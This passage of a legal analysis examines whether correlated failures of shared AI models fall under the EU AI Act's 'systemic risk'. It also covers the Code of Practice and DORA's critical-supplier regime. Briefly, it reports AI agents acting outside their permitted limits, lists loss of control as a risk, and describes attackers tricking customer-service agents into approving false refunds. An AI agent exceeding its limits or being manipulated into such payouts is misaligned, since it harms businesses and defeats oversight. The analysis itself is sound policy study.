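The market requirement is not much harder to meet. The impact on the market can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. A model that thousands of firms use has reach, and an outage in hospitals harms public health. Hacker and colleagues worry that "Union market" could exclude non-economic harms such as discrimination, and they argue for a wider reading that treats fundamental rights as part of the market's legal framework. Joint failures at banks or power companies would usually do enough economic damage to meet the requirement without that wider reading.

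The main obstacle to treating correlated failure as a systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Reach or harm can satisfy only the separate requirement of a significant impact on the Union market, so even a risk with very wide reach must be specific to what the most advanced models can do.

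Hacker and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "specific":

- The *kind* of risk exists only in the most advanced models. Hardly anything would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or spread false information.
- The *level* of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models. A model that gives a would-be bomb-maker much more help than its predecessors would qualify. A risk that is about equally high in older models would not.
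- The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models *have*, even if other models have them too, such as writing text. Many ordinary errors would then qualify.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the last meaning but conclude that the current law supports the one about levels. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is a matter of degree. Article 51 also ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training computation, which would make little sense if the term included anything a chatbot can do. They add that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are based on the same meaning.

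The definition of risk also makes correlated failures harder to cover. As the example of the twenty firms showed, sharing a model need not change the expected number of failures. A provider that multiplied probability by severity for each firm and added up the results would therefore find that monoculture makes no difference, unless it treated twenty simultaneous failures as worse than twenty separate ones.

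### Which models the duties cover

Article 51, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 51*, brings a model under the duties in either of two ways. One is that the model has high-impact capabilities, as shown by benchmarks or other technical methods. The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). A supercomputer performing a billion billion of these every second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. The count includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model before release, according to the European Commission's copy of *Recital 111*.

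This presumption does not depend on how many customers a model has. It applies to a model above the threshold that nobody uses yet, but not to one that every hospital in a country relies on if its training used only a tenth of the threshold computation. Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, which supports Hacker and colleagues' view that high capabilities alone are not enough for classification.

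The other way is a decision by the European Commission. It can designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, taking account of seven criteria in Annex XIII. Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) reproduces the list. Five criteria describe the model:

- the number of its parameters
- the quality or size of its training data
- the computation used to train it
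- the types of input and output it handles
- its results in tests of ability, including its autonomy and the tools it can use

The remaining two criteria concern how many business users and registered end users the model has. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

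The number of registered business users is a poor measure of dependence. Ten thousand hairdressers who use a model to write advertisements would reach the threshold, while forty banks that use a model to approve loans would not, although the banks' joint failure would do far more damage. The count may also miss firms that reach a model through a vendor. If one software company holds the account and supplies 300 hospitals, the provider may have a single registered business user, or none in the EU if the software company is American. The Commission can still designate a model with fewer than 10,000 business users, but no criterion measures how many essential services would stop without it.

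*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing some of the Act's rules and simplifying others, but left Articles 3(64), 3(65) and 51 and Annex XIII unchanged.

### The argument that reach is enough

Recital 110 of the AI Act could support an argument that the Act covers correlated failure. Recitals are the paragraphs before a law's articles in which legislators explain their aims. This one lists "disruptions of critical sectors" and negative effects on economic security among the systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose. According to the recital, these risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and are also affected by its reliability, its security, and how the provider releases and distributes it.

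All three factors bear on correlated failure. Firms that use the same model can make the same errors if it is unreliable, share vulnerabilities if it is insecure, and lose service together if it is available only from its provider's servers. The recital also mentions the risk of a single event setting off a chain reaction that affects "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

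Under Recital 111, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission similarly attributes systemic risks to the most advanced models or to "other models that have an equivalent impact".

The structure of the Act supports the same conclusion. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for its impact even if it is less capable than the most advanced models. If only the most advanced capabilities could create a systemic risk, the provider of a model designated this way would have extra duties but no systemic risk to assess. EU courts generally prefer interpretations that give every provision some effect.

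The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet their duties, also gives some support for treating correlated failure as a systemic risk. Appendix 1 of its safety and security chapter lists critical infrastructure and economic security among the interests at risk, and unreliable performance and the number of business users among the sources of risk. Hacker and colleagues list further characteristics that strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic under the Code. Several fit correlated failures well: the risk grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, compounds other risks and is hard to reverse.

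Supporters of this reading still have to account for the word "specific". Their best answer is that firms adopt a model widely because it is capable. A model that can handle complaints, check contracts and write software will end up in more critical services than one that can only sort emails. Hacker and colleagues make a similar argument about discrimination. They accept that the evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more biased, but argue that people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so the same bias does more harm. The same reasoning would apply to a wrong credit score.

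### The argument that the risk must come from advanced capabilities

Recitals help courts interpret a law, but the Court of Justice of the EU has repeatedly held that they have no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's articles. So Recitals 110 and 111 do not remove the word "specific" from Article 3(65). The passage of Recital 111 that mentions reach also begins by attributing systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities".

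Recital 110 also supports the broad reading less than it first appears to. It lists harmful effects without stating that every cause of them is a systemic risk. Disruption of a critical sector fits the definition if a model helped criminals attack the sector, but fits much less well if a hosting service broke down. The recital's example for critical infrastructure is a model that can control physical systems and interfere with the infrastructure. That danger comes from what a model can do, whereas most correlated failures come from a model doing its job badly or not at all.

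The Code makes the same distinction. Signatories must consider a broad range of possible risks, but a risk counts as systemic only if it also meets all three requirements of Article 3(65). The Code then specifies four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model
- cyber offence, in which a model helps to carry out serious attacks
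- harmful manipulation, in which a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

None of the four specified risks is about customers losing a model or receiving the same wrong answer. A provider following the Code could still identify correlated failure as an additional systemic risk, but it would have to decide for itself that the risk meets the definition. Hacker and colleagues expect the focus to stay on the four, and doubt that providers will consistently consider other risks, such as discrimination and false answers.

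The Code cannot settle the question, because it is not part of the law. According to the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which would mean that authorities assume a provider complies. Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, write that following the Code does give providers this presumption. Providers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, but this does not change what Article 3(65) means.

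The structural argument about Article 51 can also be answered, because designating a model for its impact would serve a purpose even if its provider had no systemic risk to assess. Once the Commission designated the model, Article 55 would still require the provider to report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

The argument that capability leads to wide adoption makes the specificity requirement very weak. The definition already includes reach as one way to meet the market requirement. If reach could also make a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, nearly any fault in a popular advanced model would qualify. Adoption also often has causes other than capability. Most American hospitals that used predictive models got them from the company that supplied their records system, so convenience probably mattered at least as much as capability.

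The narrow reading therefore fits the wording of Article 3(65) better, while the broad reading fits the concerns in the recitals better.

### Four failures under each reading

This table applies the two readings to four cases. The entries are inferences from the wording, not rulings by a court or the Commission.

| Case | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| One model misjudges credit at forty banks | Covered | Not covered, unless wide adoption counts as an effect of capability |
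| One model's outage stops hospitals | Probably covered | Not covered |
| One attack works on every customer-service agent built on a model | Covered if the damage is large enough | Possibly covered |
| Models of three providers fail on the same inputs | Doubtful | Probably not covered |

Whether wrongful credit rejections across many banks meet the requirement of specificity depends on whether the provider counts the error rate per applicant or the total harm. Suppose an older model wrongly rejects 4% of creditworthy applicants and is used by five banks, while a newer model wrongly rejects 2% and is used by forty. If each bank has 1,000 creditworthy applicants a month, the older model wrongly rejects 200 of them and the newer one 800. The newer model does four times as much harm in total, although it is half as likely to misjudge any one applicant.

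On the broad reading, the total matters, so the newer model's risk is clearly greater. The narrow reading would compare the models at the same level of use. If forty banks used the older model, it would wrongly reject 1,600 people a month, so at any given level of use the newer model's capabilities reduce the harm. Hacker and colleagues face the same problem with false answers ("hallucinations"). They cite a study that found them in 40% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 29% with the more advanced GPT-4. They think false answers could at best fall under the Act's concept of systemic risk in narrow circumstances, for example if better models make false claims more convincing.

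An outage of a model used by many hospitals would clearly harm public health, and the harm would spread through the value chain from one provider to every hospital that uses the model. But the outages at OpenAI and Cloudflare came from an operating system update and a database change, respectively, and would have stopped a much weaker model just as quickly. A hospital running a downloaded copy with the same capabilities on its own machines would have kept working. The risk therefore comes from how the provider delivers the model. The broad reading can rely on Recital 110, which mentions distribution strategies, but only as an influence on systemic risk.

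Measures that reduce a risk the Act covers could also cause a joint outage. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 because the US government feared that people could use it to find software vulnerabilities, a danger close to the Code's category of cyber offence. If hospitals had depended on Fable 5, the suspension would have reduced that danger but also stopped their services the same evening. On the narrow reading, the definition would not require the provider to count the hospitals' loss as part of the systemic risk it has to assess.

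An attack on customer-service agents is the correlated failure that the narrow reading is most likely to cover. Recital 110 lists a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the possibility of removing its safeguards among the factors that influence systemic risk. More capable models tend to be given more powers. Suppose attackers can trick an older agent half of the time, but it can only hand out €20 vouchers. A newer agent falls for the trick only 10% of the time, but it can approve refunds of €500. The expected loss per attempt rises from €10 to €50, so the more advanced model carries the higher risk, as the narrow reading requires.

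The damage may still be too small to have a significant impact on the Union market. A hundred attempts against each of 3,000 online shops would cost the shops €15 million in total, which is little compared with the EU economy. The case for systemic risk would be much stronger if the agents disclosed medical records or if attackers used them to break into other companies. Such break-ins could also fall under cyber offence, which otherwise concerns models that help attackers rather than models that are attacked.

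Article 3(65) refers to general-purpose "models" in the plural, so its wording does not limit a systemic risk to a single model. But the risk must also be able to spread across the value chain. If three banks use unrelated models from three providers and all the models reject the same applicant, no fault has passed from one bank's suppliers to another's. Recital 110 mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use", but the three models never interact. The case for coverage is stronger if the errors have a common origin, such as a dataset that all three providers used or an earlier model whose answers they trained on. That origin could count as part of the value chain, although outsiders would find a common origin hard to prove.

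Specificity is also a problem because the risk may not rise with capability. Several experiments found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, but in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the leading models were wrong together less than a third as often as the weaker ones. Someone who read the Act narrowly and compared levels of risk would conclude from those tests that the most advanced models are safer in this respect.

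### Whether capability is the right test

Hacker and colleagues think that the Act confuses what a systemic risk is with which providers should have duties to deal with it. In their own framework, a risk is systemic because the harm is large, hard to reverse, collectively greater than the sum of individual losses, and able to spread through complex connections. This test does not depend on how advanced the model is. The credit case fits the criterion of collective effects well, because an applicant refused by all forty banks has nowhere else to go.

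They class monoculture as a single-model risk. Their framework also covers multi-model risks and risks from models built into large online platforms or into institutions such as police forces and courts. They argue that the Act's definition captures little of this because it focuses on the capabilities of individual models, whereas research on systemic risk in finance has focused on interactions.

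A related objection is that the standard for "most advanced" rises as better models appear, so an older model can cease to qualify as having high-impact capabilities even though its risks and users have not changed. This could matter a great deal for monoculture, because firms may take years to build a model into their essential services and may depend on it most after newer models have overtaken it. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations reduces the problem because it is a fixed number. An old model that exceeds it is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts that the model no longer poses a systemic risk.

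Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which bases extra duties on reach. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess a listed set of harms. But a similar user count would not identify the models that matter most for correlated failure, because a model that screens payments for every bank in a country may have no individual users.

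The EU's legislators had practical reasons to focus on capability. Recital 111 describes computation as one relevant approximation of what a model can do, to be supplemented with benchmarks and adjusted as technology changes. Providers can estimate computation before they release a model, but they cannot know then how many firms will depend on the model. Hacker and colleagues agree that lawmakers may limit the duties to some providers to protect small companies, set a clear rule or focus enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. They object only to building those limits into the definition of systemic risk.

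Another defence is that dependence on a shared supplier is not specific to advanced AI. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 did far more visible damage than any language model outage so far, and CrowdStrike's product is ordinary security software. To protect hospitals from outages, it makes more sense for lawmakers to have one set of rules for all their important suppliers than to add outages to a law about AI models. This is a good argument for leaving outages out of the definition, but a weaker one for leaving out shared errors and vulnerabilities, which lie in the model itself. A bank can arrange a backup for an outage, but it has no practical way to discover that 39 other banks are rejecting the same applicants.

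Lawmakers could widen the definition of systemic risk without changing the current threshold. Companies with models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would still be the main ones with extra duties, but they would also have to assess the effects of many firms relying on one model. Hacker and colleagues propose dropping the restriction to the most advanced models and the requirement of an impact on the Union market. This would cover the credit case and probably the attack on customer-service agents. It would help less when three providers' models make the same mistakes independently, because the definition would still require the risk to spread across the value chain.

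The Commission can adjust the thresholds in Article 51 and the criteria in Annex XIII through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. It could use this power to add a criterion for dependence, such as the number of hospitals or banks that could not operate without a model. Changing the definition of systemic risk in Article 3 would require new legislation, because the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts do not extend to that article.

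## Legal texts: what the model-level duties require and who enforces them

If the Commission or a court adopted the broad reading, so that forty banks rejecting the same applicants counted as a systemic risk, the provider of their shared model would have the extra duties in Article 55, which RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces. It would have to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". It would also have to report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

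Article 55 covers risks from a model's use as well as its development, which is broad enough to include failures among customers. Most of the detail on how to comply is in the safety and security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

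### Finding the risk and judging it

A provider following the Code first lists the risks its model might create and considers what could cause each one. To apply this to joint failures, it would need to count its customers in banking, health and energy, and describe what would happen if they all lost access to the model or received the same wrong answer.

Next, the provider estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. It can express the result as a single score, a matrix that rates probability and severity separately, or a probability distribution. Only the distribution would clearly show the effect of sharing a model, because sharing can change how likely firms are to fail together without changing the expected number of failures.

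The Code also requires tests that match the model's expected use. These tests could show that a model misjudges applicants with short credit histories, but not how many banks correct for this with their own rules.

After release, the provider must monitor the model. A provider that hosts its model receives the requests of all its customers, so it could notice a small rise in blocked payments that each bank alone would miss. The Code lists privacy-preserving log analysis as one possible monitoring method, but providers can choose others. The logs alone would also not show which blocked payments were legitimate.

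Finally, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable and may offer the model only if it is. The Code's usual method is to sort models into tiers by capability. This makes little sense for outages, since an outage disrupts a hospital that depends on a weak model just as much. For risks other than the four it specifies, the Code allows other criteria. A provider could decide, for example, that no more than ten hospitals may rely on its model unless they have tested a substitute. Few companies would limit their own sales this way unprompted. The provider would also have to justify its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

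### Staged release, changes and retirements

If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it or keep the model off the market. Most of the Code's examples of safety measures are designed to prevent misuse. Filters and trained refusals can stop someone who wants help with a weapon, but they don't help a hospital whose model has gone offline. The example most relevant to correlated failures is staged access, in which a provider starts with a few customers and adds more as monitoring shows that the model is safe.

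Staging works better for some faults than others. If an update crashes a bank's payment software, everyone notices within minutes, so trying it at one bank first protects the others. A slight rise in wrongly blocked payments is harder to catch. In the earlier example, the pooled records of twenty banks would reveal it in a day, while a single trial bank would need about twenty days. Either way, the filters wrongly block about 60 extra payments before anyone can be confident of a change. The trial is still better for customers, because those with an account at another bank can pay through an unchanged filter.

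The Code mentions staging access to a model, but not staging updates to the servers and software that deliver it. Such updates caused the outages at OpenAI and Cloudflare. Regular software updates, which the Code lists as a security measure, are a sensible defence against attackers, but one of them set off the OpenAI outage. The Code sets no standards for uptime, spare capacity or recovery time.

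Its cybersecurity measures aim to prevent theft and unauthorised access. They could indirectly reduce the risk that one attack works on many deployers, because an attacker with a stolen copy of a model can study its inner workings and search for inputs that make it fail wherever it is used. The commitment does not apply to models less capable than one that anybody can download.

Customers get little protection from sudden model changes. A provider that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier case for the model's safety must reassess the risks before releasing the change. It sends the updated report to the AI Office but does not have to warn customers. Under the Code's transparency chapter, software companies that build on a model can ask for its current documentation and should receive it within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the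 Code of Practice* (2025). They could learn of a change from this documentation, but perhaps only after it had happened.

The safety chapter does not require notice of retirements either. Under its definitions, monitoring ends when the provider retires the model. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, which the chapter would not have required.

### What one provider cannot see

All these steps share a weakness, because each provider assesses only its own models. It often does not know how important its customers' uses are. A request to summarise a patient's notes may look the same whether a surgeon is waiting for the answer or a student is practising. The provider may not know about hospitals that use its model through a vendor. The Code requires providers to describe how the model is built into other systems, but only as far as they know.

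A provider also cannot tell from its own tests how far its errors overlap with a rival's. If a hospital uses model A to spot a disease and model B as a second opinion, the second opinion does not help when both models miss the same patients. The error rate in provider A's assessment would be the same whether or not the two models' misses overlap.

Samwald and colleagues included several provisions that partly answer this objection:

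- **Similar models.** A provider must consider relevant information about models with similar capabilities and tendencies, including serious incidents and near misses involving them.
- **Interactions.** Possible sources of risk include interactions with other AI systems, and models colluding or failing to coordinate.
- **Cooperation.** The preamble recognises the importance of working with companies that license, modify or build on a model, which may involve agreements to share information.

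The provision on similar models would help most against attacks. If criminals tricked a rival's customer-service agent into approving false refunds, the provider would have good reason to test the same method on its own model. Shared errors would rarely trigger the provision, because few become known as incidents. The provision on interactions suits trading agents that react to each other's sales, but not three credit models that reject the same applicant without interacting. The passage on cooperation would address the problem most directly, but it is a statement of principle in the preamble and creates no specific duty to collect information.

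Overlapping errors are easier to measure than the importance of customers' uses. A provider can usually buy access to a competitor's model and run both models on the same cases, much as the benchmark researchers compared hundreds of models. The Code also generally requires providers to let independent outside evaluators test their models. An evaluator who worked for several providers could compare the results if its confidentiality agreements allowed it.

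A provider needs information from deployers to learn how important the uses of its model are, but the documentation duty requires the provider to give information to the companies that build on its model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that firms that modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases, so even a bank that trains a model further on its own data will seldom have to assess the altered version under Article 55.

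The AI Office could fill part of this gap. It receives a report on each signatory's models, including how customers use them, so by comparing reports it could notice that several providers sell to the same sector. But its power to request more, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91*, is limited to information needed to check whether a provider complies with the Act. The AI Office could probably ask how many hospitals rely on a model if joint failure counted as a systemic risk. On the narrow reading, a provider could object that the question is unrelated to its duties.

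### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Signatories to the Code must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm the model directly or indirectly led to.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
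| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. If an outage on 1 March delayed a treatment and a patient died, but the provider only learned of this on 20 March, its report would be due by 30 March. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

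The word "irreversible", which also appears in the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the Act, could exclude many outages. If a power company lost its forecasting model for 15 hours and then recovered, the provider could argue that the disruption, even if serious, had been reversed. An outage that led to a death or serious damage to property would still fall into another category.

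The report form also fits wrong answers better than outages. It requires a root cause analysis that describes the model outputs that led to the incident, and an offline model produces no outputs. The problem with wrong answers is recognising them. Forty banks' unfair rejections might breach anti-discrimination laws, which would give the provider 15 days to report them, but somebody would first have to notice the rejections and trace them to the model.

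A provider can combine several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period. This could help the AI Office see that the incidents are related, but it would help less if the provider described them as one event without listing the firms affected. The Code asks for the "victim or affected group", which does not clearly require such a list.

A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, has no reporting deadline of its own. If a model that many hospitals use fails for an hour at night and no patient suffers, the provider should consider the failure in its risk assessment but does not have to report it separately. Reports of such near misses could show supervisors which hospitals depend on the same model.

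### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Under Article 88, a national authority that supervises AI products can ask the Commission to use its powers, but it cannot give orders to the model's provider under these rules. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute. Firms have had the longest time to build these older models into their essential services.

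Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. The AI Office can now request documents and run its own evaluations, and the Commission can require corrective measures and impose fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

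According to RGPD's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if a provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that the panel has 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can demand access to a model's learned parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, and this access can be as extensive as that of the provider's own employees.

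This would be enough to investigate many causes of joint failure. The AI Office could test several providers' models on the same cases and count the errors they share. It could also check whether a hosting system had a single weak point. Both would depend on how the Office interpreted "systemic risk", since a provider could challenge an investigation into something outside the definition.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, who represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and the other went to more than 30 companies that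 had not published summaries of their training data. Neither description mentions outages or customers' dependence on a model.

In September, the Commission increased the pressure on providers after AI agents had acted outside their permitted limits. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site Heise. So far, the only known enforcement against providers of general-purpose models appears to be requests for information, and Mondaq expects evaluations to follow.

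Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for them. A bank that only uses a vendor's finished product does not have this right. A complaint must allege a breach, and an outage alone is not a breach. If many companies complained about the same model, though, the AI Office might notice a pattern that no single company could see.

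### An order to withdraw a model

Withdrawing a model could itself cause a joint failure. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine. If 300 hospitals ran services on the model, an order with immediate effect would stop all those services at once.

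How soon an order to withdraw a model should take effect depends on how many firms rely on it. Suppose criminals using the model have a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of causing €10 billion in damage, an expected €10 million a month. If sudden withdrawal would cost 300 hospitals €1 million each, the total is €300 million, and a month's notice that avoided most of this cost would be worth the extra risk. If the chance were 1 in 10, the expected damage would be €1 billion a month, and immediate withdrawal would be cheaper. The Commission could make this comparison only if it knew how many hospitals used the model and how quickly they could switch.

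Article 93 does not require the Commission to find this out, and does not mention deployers. Its wording would still allow the Commission to decide that an immediate order was not "appropriate", ask for a filter first, or stop sales to new customers only. The AI Office can also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure, and the Commission can make any risk-reducing commitments that the provider offers binding. Those commitments could include a timetable for moving hospitals to another model.

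In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act. It can then prevent the provider from making the model available on the market. The provision does not mention firms that already depend on the model or give them time to switch.

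The right to be heard belongs mainly to the provider. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* includes a recital under which providers have the procedural rights in an earlier EU law on product safety. Under that law, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it, though the authority can skip this step in an emergency. The provider could use that time to warn its customers, but the law does not require it to. A customer such as a hospital would also struggle to challenge an order in court, because a party that is not the addressee of an EU decision must usually show that it is directly and individually concerned.

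The Commission may be reluctant to order the withdrawal of a model that many hospitals depend on, much as governments hesitate to let a very large bank fail. Providers with the most essential customers would then have less to fear from an order and less reason to fix their models quickly. This is conjecture, since the Commission is not known to have ordered a withdrawal.

Under the Code, a provider that finds a model's risks unacceptable must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary. The Code does not require the provider to weigh the harm to customers who would lose the model, or to keep an older version running for them. Anthropic's other models stayed available when it suspended Fable 5, but a provider whose older models had the same flaw might have to suspend those as well.

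For AI systems, the Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which also takes a product out of use. The difference largely disappears for a hosted model, because customers lose it as soon as the provider stops answering requests. The difference remains for downloaded models, because a provider can remove an open-weight model from its website but cannot switch off existing copies. After an order, hospitals that run the model on their own machines could keep using it, and so could anyone else who had downloaded it, including the people whose misuse had led to the order.

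## Legal texts: rules that act on the dependent firms and their suppliers

Deployers that use hosted models need a fallback in case they lose access. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare one. It covers all failures of information and communications technology (ICT), so a bank must prepare to lose a language model just as it prepares to lose its payment software. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models do not require deployers to prepare a fallback.

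### What DORA requires of a bank

Under DORA, an ICT third-party provider is any outside company that supplies a financial firm with cloud computing, software, data analytics or network infrastructure, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. A company that sells access to a language model fits this description.

Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for ICT services. If a service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm, the register must also list the main subcontractors behind it. Suppose a bank's complaint-handling software reaches OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. If the bank classes complaint handling as critical and the vendor has disclosed both companies, the register should list Microsoft and OpenAI. If either condition is not met, the register may show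 only the vendor. The standard form has categories for software, data analysis and several types of cloud service, but none for AI models. It also identifies companies rather than model versions.

DORA requires a firm to assess its concentration risk before signing a contract for a critical function. It must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already has several contracts with the same or closely connected suppliers, and then weigh the alternatives. The assessment covers only the firm's own contracts. If forty banks each have one modest contract with the same model provider, all forty can truthfully report little concentration. DORA's recitals reject strict caps on how much firms may depend on one supplier.

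The firm also needs a tested exit plan for moving each critical function to another supplier or back in-house without interrupting its services. Its contracts must cover incident notification, disaster recovery, the return of data, audits and termination, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. On 31 July 2026 the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, told firms how to apply DORA to the most advanced AI models. Their statement imposed no new duties on the models' providers, which will be affected mainly through their customers' demands.

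Supervisors have begun to ask euro-area banks for more than the register shows. According to an unnamed source in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), they want banks to map their own and their suppliers' use of AI and to be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. The source said some firms still had significant gaps.

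### Nineteen critical suppliers

DORA also requires the European Supervisory Authorities to look at the whole sector. They collect the firms' registers and use them to identify suppliers on which many firms depend, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. They apply four criteria: how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, whether they use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. These criteria measure dependence, which the AI Act's count of registered business users does not.

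The first list, from 18 November 2025, has 19 companies:

| Type of supplier | Designated companies or their subsidiaries |
|---|---|
| Cloud and databases | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Software and IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT Data, SAP, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
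| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |

The list includes no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. It does include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, which sell access to models as well as other services. A bank that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud therefore has a designated supplier, while a bank that buys the same models directly from OpenAI does not. The list still had 19 entries in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

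Cecchetti and colleagues write that DORA applies to critical suppliers only for their cloud computing and does not consider the systemic risks they create. This seems too pessimistic, because the list of critical suppliers includes telephone companies and sellers of market data, and the first criterion for choosing them concerns the stability of financial services. Cecchetti and colleagues are right that DORA aims to keep services running. It does little to address a model that stays online and misjudges the same borrowers at every bank.

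Each designated supplier has a lead overseer, which can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. It can fine a supplier for withholding information, but not for ignoring a recommendation. If a supplier ignores one, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. DORA requires the authorities to give the banks time to adjust, but the AI Act gives deployers no such protection when the Commission orders a model's withdrawal. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that risk managers doubted how much control this gives EU supervisors over American cloud companies, some of which are on the list through EU subsidiaries.

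DORA also requires firms across the financial sector to report major incidents and when they happened. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them began at outside suppliers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. The average firm had 0.18 major incidents that year, a rate of one every five or six years, so it could learn little about common causes from its own record. The pooled reports showed some common causes, including the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. The reports leave out problems too small to count as major, such as a slight rise in wrongly blocked payments.

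### The UK's nine

The UK regime for critical third parties works in a similar way, but the Treasury chooses the suppliers, after consulting the financial regulators. It may designate a company only if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three companies that provide payment or back-office technology, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Five of the nine groups are also on the EU's list.

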